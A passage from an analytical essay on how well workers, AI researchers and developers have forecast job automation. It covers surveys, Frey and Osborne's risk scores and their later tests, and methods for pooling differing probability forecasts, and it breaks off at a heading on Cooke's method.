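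Researchers could detect a bias before the outcome is known by asking workers for probabilities. If a representative sample gave an average chance of 10% that their own job would disappear, but expected 30% of all jobs to disappear, their answers would be inconsistent as a group, because the average risk across all workers has to equal the expected share of jobs lost. Pew, Quartz and Udemy didn't ask for these numbers.

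Pew's two questions also concern different events. Machines could do "much" of today's work while nearly every occupation survives with fewer people or different tasks. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen examined what had become of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and attributed the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, to automation. By that standard, the 80% who expected their occupation to exist in 50 years were cautious, although many will be wrong that it will exist "in its current form".

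Smith's figures show that workers' answers to the long-range question are a poor guide to their fears. Forty-one percent of manual workers said their job would definitely exist in 50 years, compared with 23% of managers. But 17% of manual workers were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job to a machine, compared with 5% of people in other work. These views are consistent, since a warehouse worker can believe both that there will always be warehouse workers and that their employer may soon need fewer of them.

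Udemy's comparison has a different problem, because it compares two kinds of worry. A nurse who feels her own job is safe may still worry about how unemployment would affect her children, her neighbours or her taxes.

The Quartz survey is the only one of the three whose deadline has passed. In July 2022 the United States, where most of the respondents lived, had more jobs than in July 2017, despite the pandemic. If the readers meant anything close to half of all jobs, their forecast about everyone else was far too pessimistic. Nearly all of the 91% who saw no risk to their own job were right, at least about automation.

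Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a more balanced pair of questions. In August 2024, 35% of American adults expected AI to affect the country negatively over 20 years, and 17% positively. 43% thought AI was more likely to harm them personally, and 24% thought it was more likely to benefit them. The raw percentages aren't comparable because only the first question let people answer "equally positive and negative". Among those who took a side, 67% expected harm to the country and 64% expected harm to themselves, so they were only slightly more optimistic about themselves.

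### What workers know about losing their jobs

Some long-running surveys provide a better test because they ask workers how likely they are to lose their job and interview them again later. *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren, 2017) used one of these, the US Health and Retirement Study, which follows older Americans. Workers rated their chance of losing their job within a year from 0 to 100. The average answer was about 16%, but only about 3% lost their jobs.

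These workers overestimated the risk by a factor of five. A forecaster who gave every worker a 3% chance would have had an average Brier score of 0.029, compared with 0.046 for giving everyone 16%. Part of the error probably arises because many people say 50% when they mean they don't know, and because small risks are hard to put into numbers.

Still, workers who stated a higher chance of losing their jobs were more likely to lose them, even compared with people of similar age, pay and occupation. Hendren argues that this private knowledge explains why companies don't sell unemployment insurance, since the people most eager to buy it would be those who expected to need it. Stephens (2004), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, had already found in the same survey that workers' expectations predicted job loss. Dickerson and Green (2012), in *Fears and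 Realisations of Employment Insecurity*, found that such expectations also predicted job loss in Australia and Germany.

Workers thus judge fairly well who is at risk but misjudge how large the risk is. Similarly, the programmers in METR's study could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged how much AI would change how long a task took.

We can't assume that workers would overrate the risk of automation in the same way. People lose jobs because a firm closes, a contract ends or a manager dislikes them, and they often see the signs months ahead, such as the company losing its largest customer. They learn almost nothing from these signs about the future of their occupation, and nobody sees comparable signs of what a machine will do in 20 years.

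Losing a job is also different from the decline of an occupation. In 2019 American employers laid off or discharged workers more than 20 million times, while total employment grew by about two million. An occupation can also shrink without layoffs if employers stop replacing people who leave, as many call centres have done, and every worker in it could then truthfully report no chance of a layoff.

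The studies are still useful evidence against a general habit of denial. If people were in denial about losing their jobs, we would expect them to underestimate the chance, but they greatly overestimated it.

### AI researchers on their own job

AI researchers are the best test of whether people are too optimistic about their own jobs, because ignorance of the technology can't explain their confidence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey received 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. Some respondents estimated when particular jobs would become "fully automatable", meaning that machines could do them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not the machines were actually used.

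The table shows how many years after 2016 respondents expected the chance of this to reach 50%. Grace and colleagues grouped the respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates.

| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All jobs | 131 | 169 | 104 |

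All three groups expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers decades after surgeons. They gave dates between 2026 and 2029 for truck drivers and between 2096 and 2140 for AI researchers. The Asian group's date for AI researchers was five years later than its date for all jobs, which is impossible because AI research is one of those jobs. The sample was small, so this may be noise.

AI research could plausibly be automated late, because a machine that could do it would need a very general kind of intelligence. This would explain a gap of several decades between the automation of truck drivers and that of AI researchers. But such a machine could also help to automate everything else, so the remaining jobs should disappear soon afterwards. European and North American respondents instead expected the last job to be automated 45 to 50 years after AI research.

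The forecasts also conflict with other respondents' answers in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked most people when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The North American group gave a 50% chance of this within 74 years, and the Asian group within 30. AI research consists of tasks, so these estimates imply that machines could do all of it 50 to 79 years before the forecast date for replacing AI researchers. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the people who answered each question should have held roughly the same views.

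### How much the wording matters

Asking about tasks or about occupations changed the answer by decades in every round of the survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of each event:

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
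| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. Respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work, or may have forecast adoption even though the question was only about feasibility. Thinking about particular jobs first may also have changed their answers.

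A subtler difference in wording also affected the answers. Half of the respondents in 2023 named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. The others stated the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34 years.

These effects are large enough to explain much of what looks like own-job optimism. In 2016 the respondents expected machines to do publishable mathematical research, which is a task, in 43 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks raised the general forecast from 45 years to 122, a factor of 2.7. Multiplying 43 years by 2.7 gives about 116, which is within the range for AI researchers, so the respondents may have considered their own work about as hard to automate as a mathematician's. The calculation is rough,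 because the same factor would imply that they expected machines to master the tasks of truck driving in only about four years.

The 2023 survey drew replies from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted, and the results showed more signs of the same pattern. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category of answers was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. This category includes programmers, who were already using AI to write code by then. Respondents may have named computing jobs because they wanted to believe they were safe, or because they knew those jobs best and could see the difficulties in automating them.

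The date by which respondents expected machines to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found 2060 for a similar question in late 2019. After ChatGPT appeared, the date for every task moved 13 years closer in a single year, and the date for every occupation 48 years closer. If one year of news could change the forecasts this much, the earlier ones deserved little confidence. The survey organisation AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

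AI researchers also expected human-level AI later than outsiders did, which is the opposite of what we might assume. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked experts and non-experts when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The typical AI expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 and the typical robotics expert by 2065, while non-experts said 2039. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the experts were also more cautious about how many occupations were at risk. Academic researchers' views differed from those of the executives whose predictions often appear in newspapers.

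### AI experts and the public, job by job

Comparing insiders with outsiders who answered the same question tests optimism about one's own job better than the dates alone. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, who had written or presented work at AI conferences, between August and October 2024. It asked about half of each sample about each job. The table shows how many in each group expected AI to lead to fewer such jobs in the United States over 20 years.

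| Job | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 27% |
| Medical doctors | 28% | 18% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| All jobs | 64% | 39% |

The experts didn't expect software engineering, the job on the list closest to their own, to be spared. Half of them, and almost the same share of the public, expected fewer software engineers, while 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs overall. One expert told Pew that better automatic coding was "in competition with my job" but still found it exciting.

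This seems to conflict with the researchers who named computing jobs as the last to be automated. But Pew asked about future employment, and Grace and colleagues asked what AI will be able to do. Someone could consistently believe that AI will let a small team do the work of a large one long before it can work without the team. Many AI experts may also consider software engineering routine, but not their own research.

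Experts and the general public disagreed most about truck drivers, by 29 points. The experts may know more about self-driving software, but neither they nor most of the public have special knowledge of freight. In the RAND panel, about 24% of drivers expected "a lot fewer" trucking jobs, although their forecasts covered only ten years. Pew's forecasts run until 2044, so we can't yet tell which group was right about any of these jobs.

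The public has since become gloomier. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

### Milestones that arrived early

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower achievements, and several of those dates have passed or become obviously too late. These are some of the forecasts from Grace and colleagues, with what happened:

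| Milestone | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About the start of 2020 | Roughly on time: the program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Late |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2024 | About three years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | Early 2026 | About three years early |
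| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | About 25 years early |

In 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human score was 90. The respondents had expected this to take 34 years, but it took about nine.

Their successors in 2023 also expected mathematics to take a long time. They predicted it would take 22 years for machines to routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both milestones require the machine to work without human help, and the first also requires it to choose what to prove.

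In both surveys, respondents expected the most abstract work to be automated last. The 2016 respondents predicted dates that were much too late for essays, code and mathematics, and too early for laundry. This suggests that at least part of their error about AI research came from overestimating how hard intellectual work in general is for machines, not just their own.

More recently, experts have still tended to underestimate AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems. Scores on the survey's benchmarks rose faster than most forecasters had expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast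 AI progress in 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

### Automated researchers by 2026

The laboratories' targets are decades earlier than anything in the surveys. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an internal goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said OpenAI might "totally fail" at this. A goal differs from a forecast because OpenAI can put money and staff into meeting it. Altman was also talking to possible investors and recruits.

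The first deadline has passed, and Altman didn't say what an intern had to be able to do. Two tests from the autumn of 2026 give some evidence of whether AI had reached that level, although neither tested the internal system he had promised.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments, a skill researchers often call taste. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power spent on experiments.

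That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At this rate, models would have matched the best human attempts only about four months before Opus 5.5. Researchers might have expected to keep choosing experiments longer than any other part of their job, so this result is strong evidence against forecasts that the automation of AI research is 80 or more years away.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

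On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff were judging how well the models did the staff's own jobs, so optimism about keeping those jobs could have made them harsher, but the faults they list would matter to any employer.

The two results are compatible because TasteVal measured one part of research, while Epoch graded whole pieces of work. A model can be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still write a report that misses the main point. That describes a gifted intern fairly well, and a more experienced person checks an intern's work, so Altman's first target looks roughly met on capability. He had also said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, which outsiders can't easily verify.

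The March 2028 target is much harder to meet, because a "true" researcher would have to work without that supervision. Anthropic made a broader forecast in March 2025, telling the US government to expect systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That date hasn't quite passed, so the forecast is still unresolved.

Neither trucking nor AI research is fully automatable yet by the standard of the 2016 survey, so those forecasts can't be judged yet. But AI can already outperform experts at an important part of AI research, while driverless trucks still depend on people for loading and most local driving. The respondents expected AI research to become fully automatable between 67 and 113 years after trucking. A gap of even 20 years would now be surprising, and AI research could become fully automatable first.

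## Where each side went wrong, and why

Developers mostly expected change too early, while insiders were wrong in both directions. In the table, "too early" means that a forecaster expected a change sooner than it happened, and "too late" means that the change happened sooner than the forecaster expected. People who both do the job and build the technology are listed under their main role, so Erickson counts as a radiologist and Dostert as a developer.

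| Occupation | Forecasters | Capability | Adoption | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Insiders | Too early | Too early | About right so far |
| Radiologists | Developers | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Truck drivers | Insiders | Too late | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Truck drivers | Developers | Too early, except Aurora | Unresolved, probably too early | Unresolved, growth probably overstated |
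| Translators | Insiders | No dated forecast | No dated forecast | Too late: expected growth in 2024, but work fell |
| Translators | Developers | Too early (Dostert), too late (Bar-Hillel's "never") | No dated forecast | No dated forecast |
| Customer service agents | Insiders | No dated forecast | No dated forecast | No dated forecast |
| Customer service agents | Developers | No dated forecast | Too early | Too early |
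| Programmers | Insiders | Too early | About right for AI tools, too late for agents | No dated forecast |
| Programmers | Developers | Slightly too early | Too early for the industry, about right for leading laboratories | Unresolved, probably too early |

In all nine cells where developers have a settled forecast, at least one was too early. This probably overstates how often developers err, since several cells rest on one or two people whom journalists quoted for their boldness. Six of the nine empty cells belong to insiders, mostly because nobody asked them for a date.

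With so few cases, almost any explanation will fit one of them. It is more informative to ask where each explanation fails.

### Treating one task as the whole job

Hinton's forecast about radiologists fits this explanation best, because he treated interpreting scans as the whole job.

The explanation fits Otto worst. Ron planned to automate only highway driving and leave the rest to a person aboard, but he still missed his predicted date because that one task took longer than he expected.

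Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that automation's effect on workers also depends on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. If software takes over the expert tasks, pay falls, but less expert people can enter the occupation. If it takes over the simple tasks, pay rises, but fewer people qualify. A forecaster could therefore be right about the number of jobs and wrong about pay.

Translation in the 2010s seems to fit the first pattern, because post-editing spread and pay weakened while the number of jobs grew. Customer service should fit the second, with pay rising as chatbots take the easy questions, but agents' pay has lagged slightly behind inflation, possibly because of offshoring.

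### Ignoring growth in demand

Programming is the clearest example of a scale effect. Forecasts like Simon's failed partly because demand for software grew faster than new tools reduced the labour needed to write it.

Hinton has also blamed the scale effect for his mistake about radiologists, but cheaper reading can't fully explain why their numbers grew. BLS cites American Medical Association figures showing that the number of radiologists treating patients rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019, mostly before AI tools were common. Their share of all physicians treating patients fell from 4.40% to 4.26% between 2014 and 2019. Radiology was growing because health care was growing, and Hinton could have looked that up in 2016 without knowing how AI would affect the price of a scan.

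This explanation fails for trucking. Uber built its model around a very large scale effect, and its forecast of job growth still looks far too high. Growth in demand also helps workers only if the extra work requires people. Cheaper translation has probably led companies to translate more text, but machines can translate much of the additional text.

### Underrating law, liability and the cost of installation

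Public insurers in the United States require a physician to do the final read, so even software that matched radiologists on every scan could not have replaced them by the dates developers gave. Installation is a smaller obstacle, though few European radiology departments had a dedicated AI budget in 2024.

Programming fits this explanation worst. A programmer needs no licence to use a coding assistant and can install one in minutes, yet Amodei's forecast was too early for the industry as a whole. Companies had to change how they reviewed and tested code, and many programmers didn't want AI to write it. These are also obstacles to adoption, but they have little to do with law or the price of equipment.

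Some insiders made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much the law would slow automation. Siegel did this with radiology software, as did the trucker who expected the government to require a driver on board for decades.

### Incentives to sell, recruit, reassure or bargain

Financial incentives alone don't explain the direction of a forecast. Khosla and Uber both had money at stake, but Khosla predicted that radiologists would become obsolete and Uber predicted more jobs for truckers. Incentives explain more if we consider the forecaster's audience. Uber and the radiology vendors needed the goodwill of the workers, so they had reason to reassure them. Someone asking a funder or an employer for money has reason to promise early results. Dostert, who wanted research money for Georgetown, fits this pattern best.

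METR's trial is the hardest case to explain by the forecasters' motives. METR paid the economists and machine-learning experts more for accurate forecasts, and most had no obvious reason to exaggerate the tools' benefits, yet they overestimated those benefits even more than the programmers did.

Self-interest also doesn't explain why some insiders forecast large losses for their own occupation. About a quarter of the truckers in the RAND panel expected far fewer jobs within ten years. A union can use such a forecast in bargaining, but a driver gains nothing by giving it in a survey. Optimism about their own jobs would have led these drivers to predict smaller losses.

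### Insiders' limited knowledge of the technology

The truckers who thought trucks with no one in the cab were 30 years away fit this explanation best, because they couldn't see the developers' test results and had heard many promises fail. CIOL's outdated message about non-European languages is a similar case. Linguists once had good evidence for it, but the software improved faster than they realized.

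Ignorance of AI doesn't explain every error. The clearest exception is METR's programmers, who misjudged whether the tools made them faster even after using them for weeks. Ignorance also doesn't always make people expect change too late. Among the European radiologists surveyed in 2019, those who knew least about AI were the most likely to fear replacement.

### Extrapolating from today's tools

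Bar-Hillel is the clearest example of someone judging future machines by existing ones. He assumed that machines would always depend on facts that people had written down for them, as they did in 1960. Programmers who had no plans to use agents in 2025 may have made the same kind of mistake, judging the next year's agents by the ones they had tried.

But this explains only the forecasts that put automation too late. It fits Hinton worst, because he expected software to become much better than it was in 2016. He wrongly assumed that rapid progress in recognising objects in photographs would carry over to the whole of radiology. Most of the developers in the table made errors more like Hinton's than Bar-Hillel's.

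### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Applying a single method to hundreds of occupations tests developers' judgement better than collecting a few memorable quotations. The best-known example is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The estimate started from the opinions of machine-learning researchers, so it is some evidence of how well developers can judge other people's jobs.

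Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstructed the method:

1. At a workshop in Oxford in early 2013, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers considered 70 occupations whose labels they felt confident about. They asked whether the best existing equipment could do all the job's tasks, given enough data, and answered yes for 37 of them and no for 33.
2. They chose nine ratings from O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations. The ratings represented three things that machines found hard: perception and handling objects, creativity, and social intelligence.
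3. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 labels, to learn which ratings went with a yes. The model then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was at least 0.7, and added up all the jobs in such occupations.

Each step involved a judgement call. The share of jobs at high risk would have been 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9.

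Coelli and Borland are most critical of the labels. The group labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, though O*NET's list of their tasks includes interviewing workers and advising managers. The group also had to assume that the data were available, though collecting information is a large part of many of these jobs. Coelli and Borland suspect that technology experts naturally tend to expect large effects from technology. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence about the people at the workshop, who labelled nearly half the occupations safe. These included all physicians, three years before Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five or ten years.

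The model also produced results that Frey and Osborne's theory doesn't explain. They had argued that work requiring manual dexterity would be hard to automate, but the model gave occupations that needed more of it a higher probability on average. Most of the probabilities were near 0 or 1, so they described two waves of automation with a pause between them. Coelli and Borland think the scarcity of probabilities in between is more likely an artefact of the type of model and the nearly even split of the labels.

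### What happened to the jobs at risk

Frey and Osborne forecast what machines would be capable of in the next decade or two, so it would be unfair to score their work as a forecast that 47% of jobs would be gone. Coelli and Borland used a fairer test, asking whether occupations with higher automation probabilities at least did worse than the others.

Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.148). The full set of probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0, and this was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). But the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

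Economists already had a simpler way to sort jobs, by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or mental. When Coelli and Borland accounted for this, the gap shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Routine mental work, such as clerical and sales jobs, grew by only about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12%. Frey and Osborne had put 81% of the routine mental jobs at high risk, so their probabilities largely repeated the older classification.

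Five years is a short time to test a forecast for a decade or two, but later studies have reached similar conclusions. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) looked at 21 countries over about a decade and found that employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. Employment grew in every country and, according to the OECD's brief on the study, grew faster in the countries that had faced more risk in 2012. Risk scores therefore helped somewhat to predict which jobs would grow slowly, but not whether a country would lose jobs overall.

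Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, tested Frey and Osborne's scores on American data for 2019–24. Low-risk occupations again had stronger employment than the others, while wages rose in every risk group. They also tested a newer score, based on what people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant for. The occupations where AI was most applicable by that measure gained jobs overall, so a high score didn't mean decline there either, at least by 2024.

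The scores do much worse at predicting who will be out of work. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) used records of unemployment benefits by occupation, state and month from 2010 to 2020. Frey and Osborne's score explained 0.1% of the variation in the risk of receiving benefits. The best single score explained 10.7%, and all the scores combined explained 29.1%. But Frank and colleagues used the same unemployment data to choose how to weight the combined scores, and several of the scores didn't exist until late in the decade, so nobody could have made this forecast in 2010. Benefit records also miss jobs that disappear through attrition, when workers leave and employers don't replace them.

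Automation may be easier to predict than its effect on jobs. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) compared vulnerability scores with 1,505 expert reports of how automated American jobs were between 1999 and 2019. The scores, pay and employment together explained about 15% of the variation in reported automation. But Hanson reports in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that jobs which became more automated showed no corresponding change in pay or employment. If so, even a perfect forecast of which jobs would be automated would have been little help in predicting which would shrink.

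Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation for the five occupations in the scorecard were 79% for heavy truck drivers, 55% for customer service representatives, 48% for computer programmers, 38% for translators and 0.4% for physicians. Only truck drivers were above the high-risk line, and automation has taken almost none of their jobs. Translators were well below the line but have lost perhaps a sixth of their jobs since employment peaked. The researchers of 2013 were right about physicians, but they seem not to have expected machines to handle language so soon.

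Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts* reports that Frey and Osborne now consider remote jobs more likely to be automated and expect companies mostly to keep a person involved. Their new view of remote jobs moves the risk from truckers towards translators and programmers.

### Rating tasks instead of jobs

The most common objection to the 47% figure is that Frey and Osborne treated whole occupations as automatable. *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) argued that high-risk occupations still contain many tasks that are hard to automate. It used individual workers' descriptions of what they do and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at risk. A later OECD estimate, reported by Hyee, was 10% for the United States and 14% across countries.

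The fall from 47% to 9% probably doesn't measure how much error comes from confusing a task with a job. Coelli and Borland attribute most of it to coarse data, because the worker survey sorted everyone into just 39 occupational groups, which blurred the differences between occupations. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021), which repeated the exercise with Austrian experts, also found that estimates differ mainly because of how researchers build their models. The lower figures may still be closer to the truth, but the gap doesn't prove that the higher one came from confusing tasks with jobs.

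Osborne later moved to rating tasks. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) collected more than 4,500 ratings from over 150 experts in machine learning, robotics and AI on how far machines could already do specific tasks. This question is closer to what the experts know, and it doesn't require them to predict what will happen to the job.

Reviewing every occupation by hand doesn't guarantee better forecasts. The think tank ITIF reviewed them this way for *Unfortunately, Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017), which called the Oxford study "just plain wrong" and put at most 8% of jobs at high risk. That 8% included translators, because ITIF assumed that live translation had a strong chance of phasing them out within ten years. The ten years end in August 2027, and tens of thousands of Americans still work as translators and interpreters.

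### Are specialists too optimistic in general?

Tichy studied large German and Austrian Delphi surveys about future technology in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002; published in a journal in 2004). In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions more than once and see the group's answers between rounds, so they can revise their own. The Austrian survey ran from 1996 to 1998 and generally looked 15 years ahead, according to *WP 1* (2003), a review of such exercises.

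Tichy found that the more respondents said they knew about a subject, the more optimistic they were about it. Top specialists in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. He thought specialists were too involved in their subject and underestimated the problems of putting an innovation into practice and getting people to use it. He recommended panels that mix specialists with people who know less.

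Tichy was writing about ten years before the end of the period covered by the Austrian forecasts. He could show that specialists were more optimistic than other experts, but not yet that they were more often wrong.

The record on jobs supports Tichy on adoption, where developers' forecasts were usually too early and business executives gave some of the earliest dates. It doesn't support him on capability in general. In METR's trial, the economists were as over-optimistic as the machine-learning experts. In 2016, AI researchers' forecasts of when machines would match the best students at mathematics were decades too late. Tichy's own results may explain the difference, since he found the strongest optimism about the least pioneering innovations. Specialists may overestimate how fast a familiar technology will spread and still fail to foresee a breakthrough.

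### Forecasts of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. It reported that experts and non-experts gave almost the same dates, and about a third of each group placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. People have often cited this as evidence that AI experts know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive.

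That comparison was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used one that recorded whether the forecast rested on expert authority, so people such as Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Both men accept the correction. Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again:

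| Forecasters | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the researchers closest to the goal were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. This resembles Tichy's result. A simple explanation, from AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), is that people who are optimistic about a technology choose to work on it. AI Impacts guessed that this self-selection makes the median forecast about two decades earlier, and that the tendency to publish early dates moves it by less than another decade.

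Selection could affect insiders too. Someone who thinks translation has no future is less likely to train as a translator and more likely to leave, so those who remain may be unusually hopeful. The two sides could then disagree even if nobody changed their mind to suit their job.

Armstrong and Sotala's other argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Drawing on research into expert judgement, they wrote that experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasting human-level AI meets almost none of these conditions. Forecasting jobs meets more of them, because many of those forecasts have deadlines within a few years and governments count the workers.

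But feedback may help less than they suggest. METR's programmers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down, because they couldn't see how long each task would have taken without it. Regular checking also hadn't made the BLS projections more accurate by the time of Rosenthal's review.

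## How to weight workers' and developers' forecasts

Suppose a developer sees an 80% chance that an occupation will lose a quarter of its jobs within ten years, and someone who does the job sees a 10% chance. A forecaster who needs one number can combine the two forecasts directly, or split the question into parts and rely on each person for the parts they know best. Splitting seems better suited to forecasts about jobs, though the evidence for it is indirect.

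### Averaging whole forecasts

The simple average of 80% and 10% is 45%. Statisticians call this linear pooling, and it is the most popular way to combine expert forecasts, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017). The main alternative, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, is logarithmic pooling, which averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 80% is odds of 4 and 10% is odds of 1/9. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the square root of their product:

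√(4 × 1/9) = 2/3, which is a probability of 40%

A five-point difference between the methods hardly matters when the forecasters are 70 points apart. The choice of method matters more when someone gives an extreme answer. If the insider had said 0.1%, the simple average would be 40% and the log-odds average 6%. If the insider had said "never" and meant 0%, the log-odds average would be 0% whatever the developer thought. People in these disputes use "never" and "obvious" freely, so the simple average is safer for forecasts taken from quotations.

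If you can't tell which forecaster is right, averaging their forecasts also guarantees a better expected Brier score than picking one at random. If the jobs disappear, the developer's 80% forecast scores 0.04 and the insider's 10% forecast scores 0.81 (lower is better). Picking at random would then score 0.425 on average, while the 45% forecast scores about 0.30. If the jobs survive, picking at random scores 0.325 on average and the 45% forecast about 0.20. The improvement is the square of half the gap between the forecasts either way (0.35² ≈ 0.12), so averaging helps more when the forecasts are further apart.

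Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule is correct. A simple average is correct when the two forecasts apply to alternative situations that are equally likely. For example, the developer may be assuming that regulators will let the software work unsupervised, while the insider assumes they won't. Averaging log-odds is correct when, for instance, both people rely on the same evidence, but then their forecasts would be unlikely to differ by 70 points.

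If their evidence is independent, neither average is correct. Suppose both people started from the 15% base rate for occupations that shrink this much. The insider's 10% is only slightly lower, so the insider has weak evidence against a decline, while the developer must have strong evidence for one to reach 80%. To combine their forecasts, we multiply their odds and divide by the odds of the base rate, which gives 4 × 1/9 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 2.5, or a 72% chance. But this assumes that both people are well calibrated, meaning that events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and the developers' record gives us little reason to think they are.

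Some forecasters push the average forecast further from 50% because they think it is too cautious when each person has only part of the evidence. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a formula for this in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using data from more than 1,300 experts. Tammet and colleagues report that the technique has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. It seems risky for forecasts about automation because it will exaggerate developers' error if most of them share the same bias.

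Averaging log odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates. Suppose three people forecast whether an occupation will grow, shrink or stay about the same size. Each gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The log-odds average gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, even though one of them must happen.

### Cooke's method

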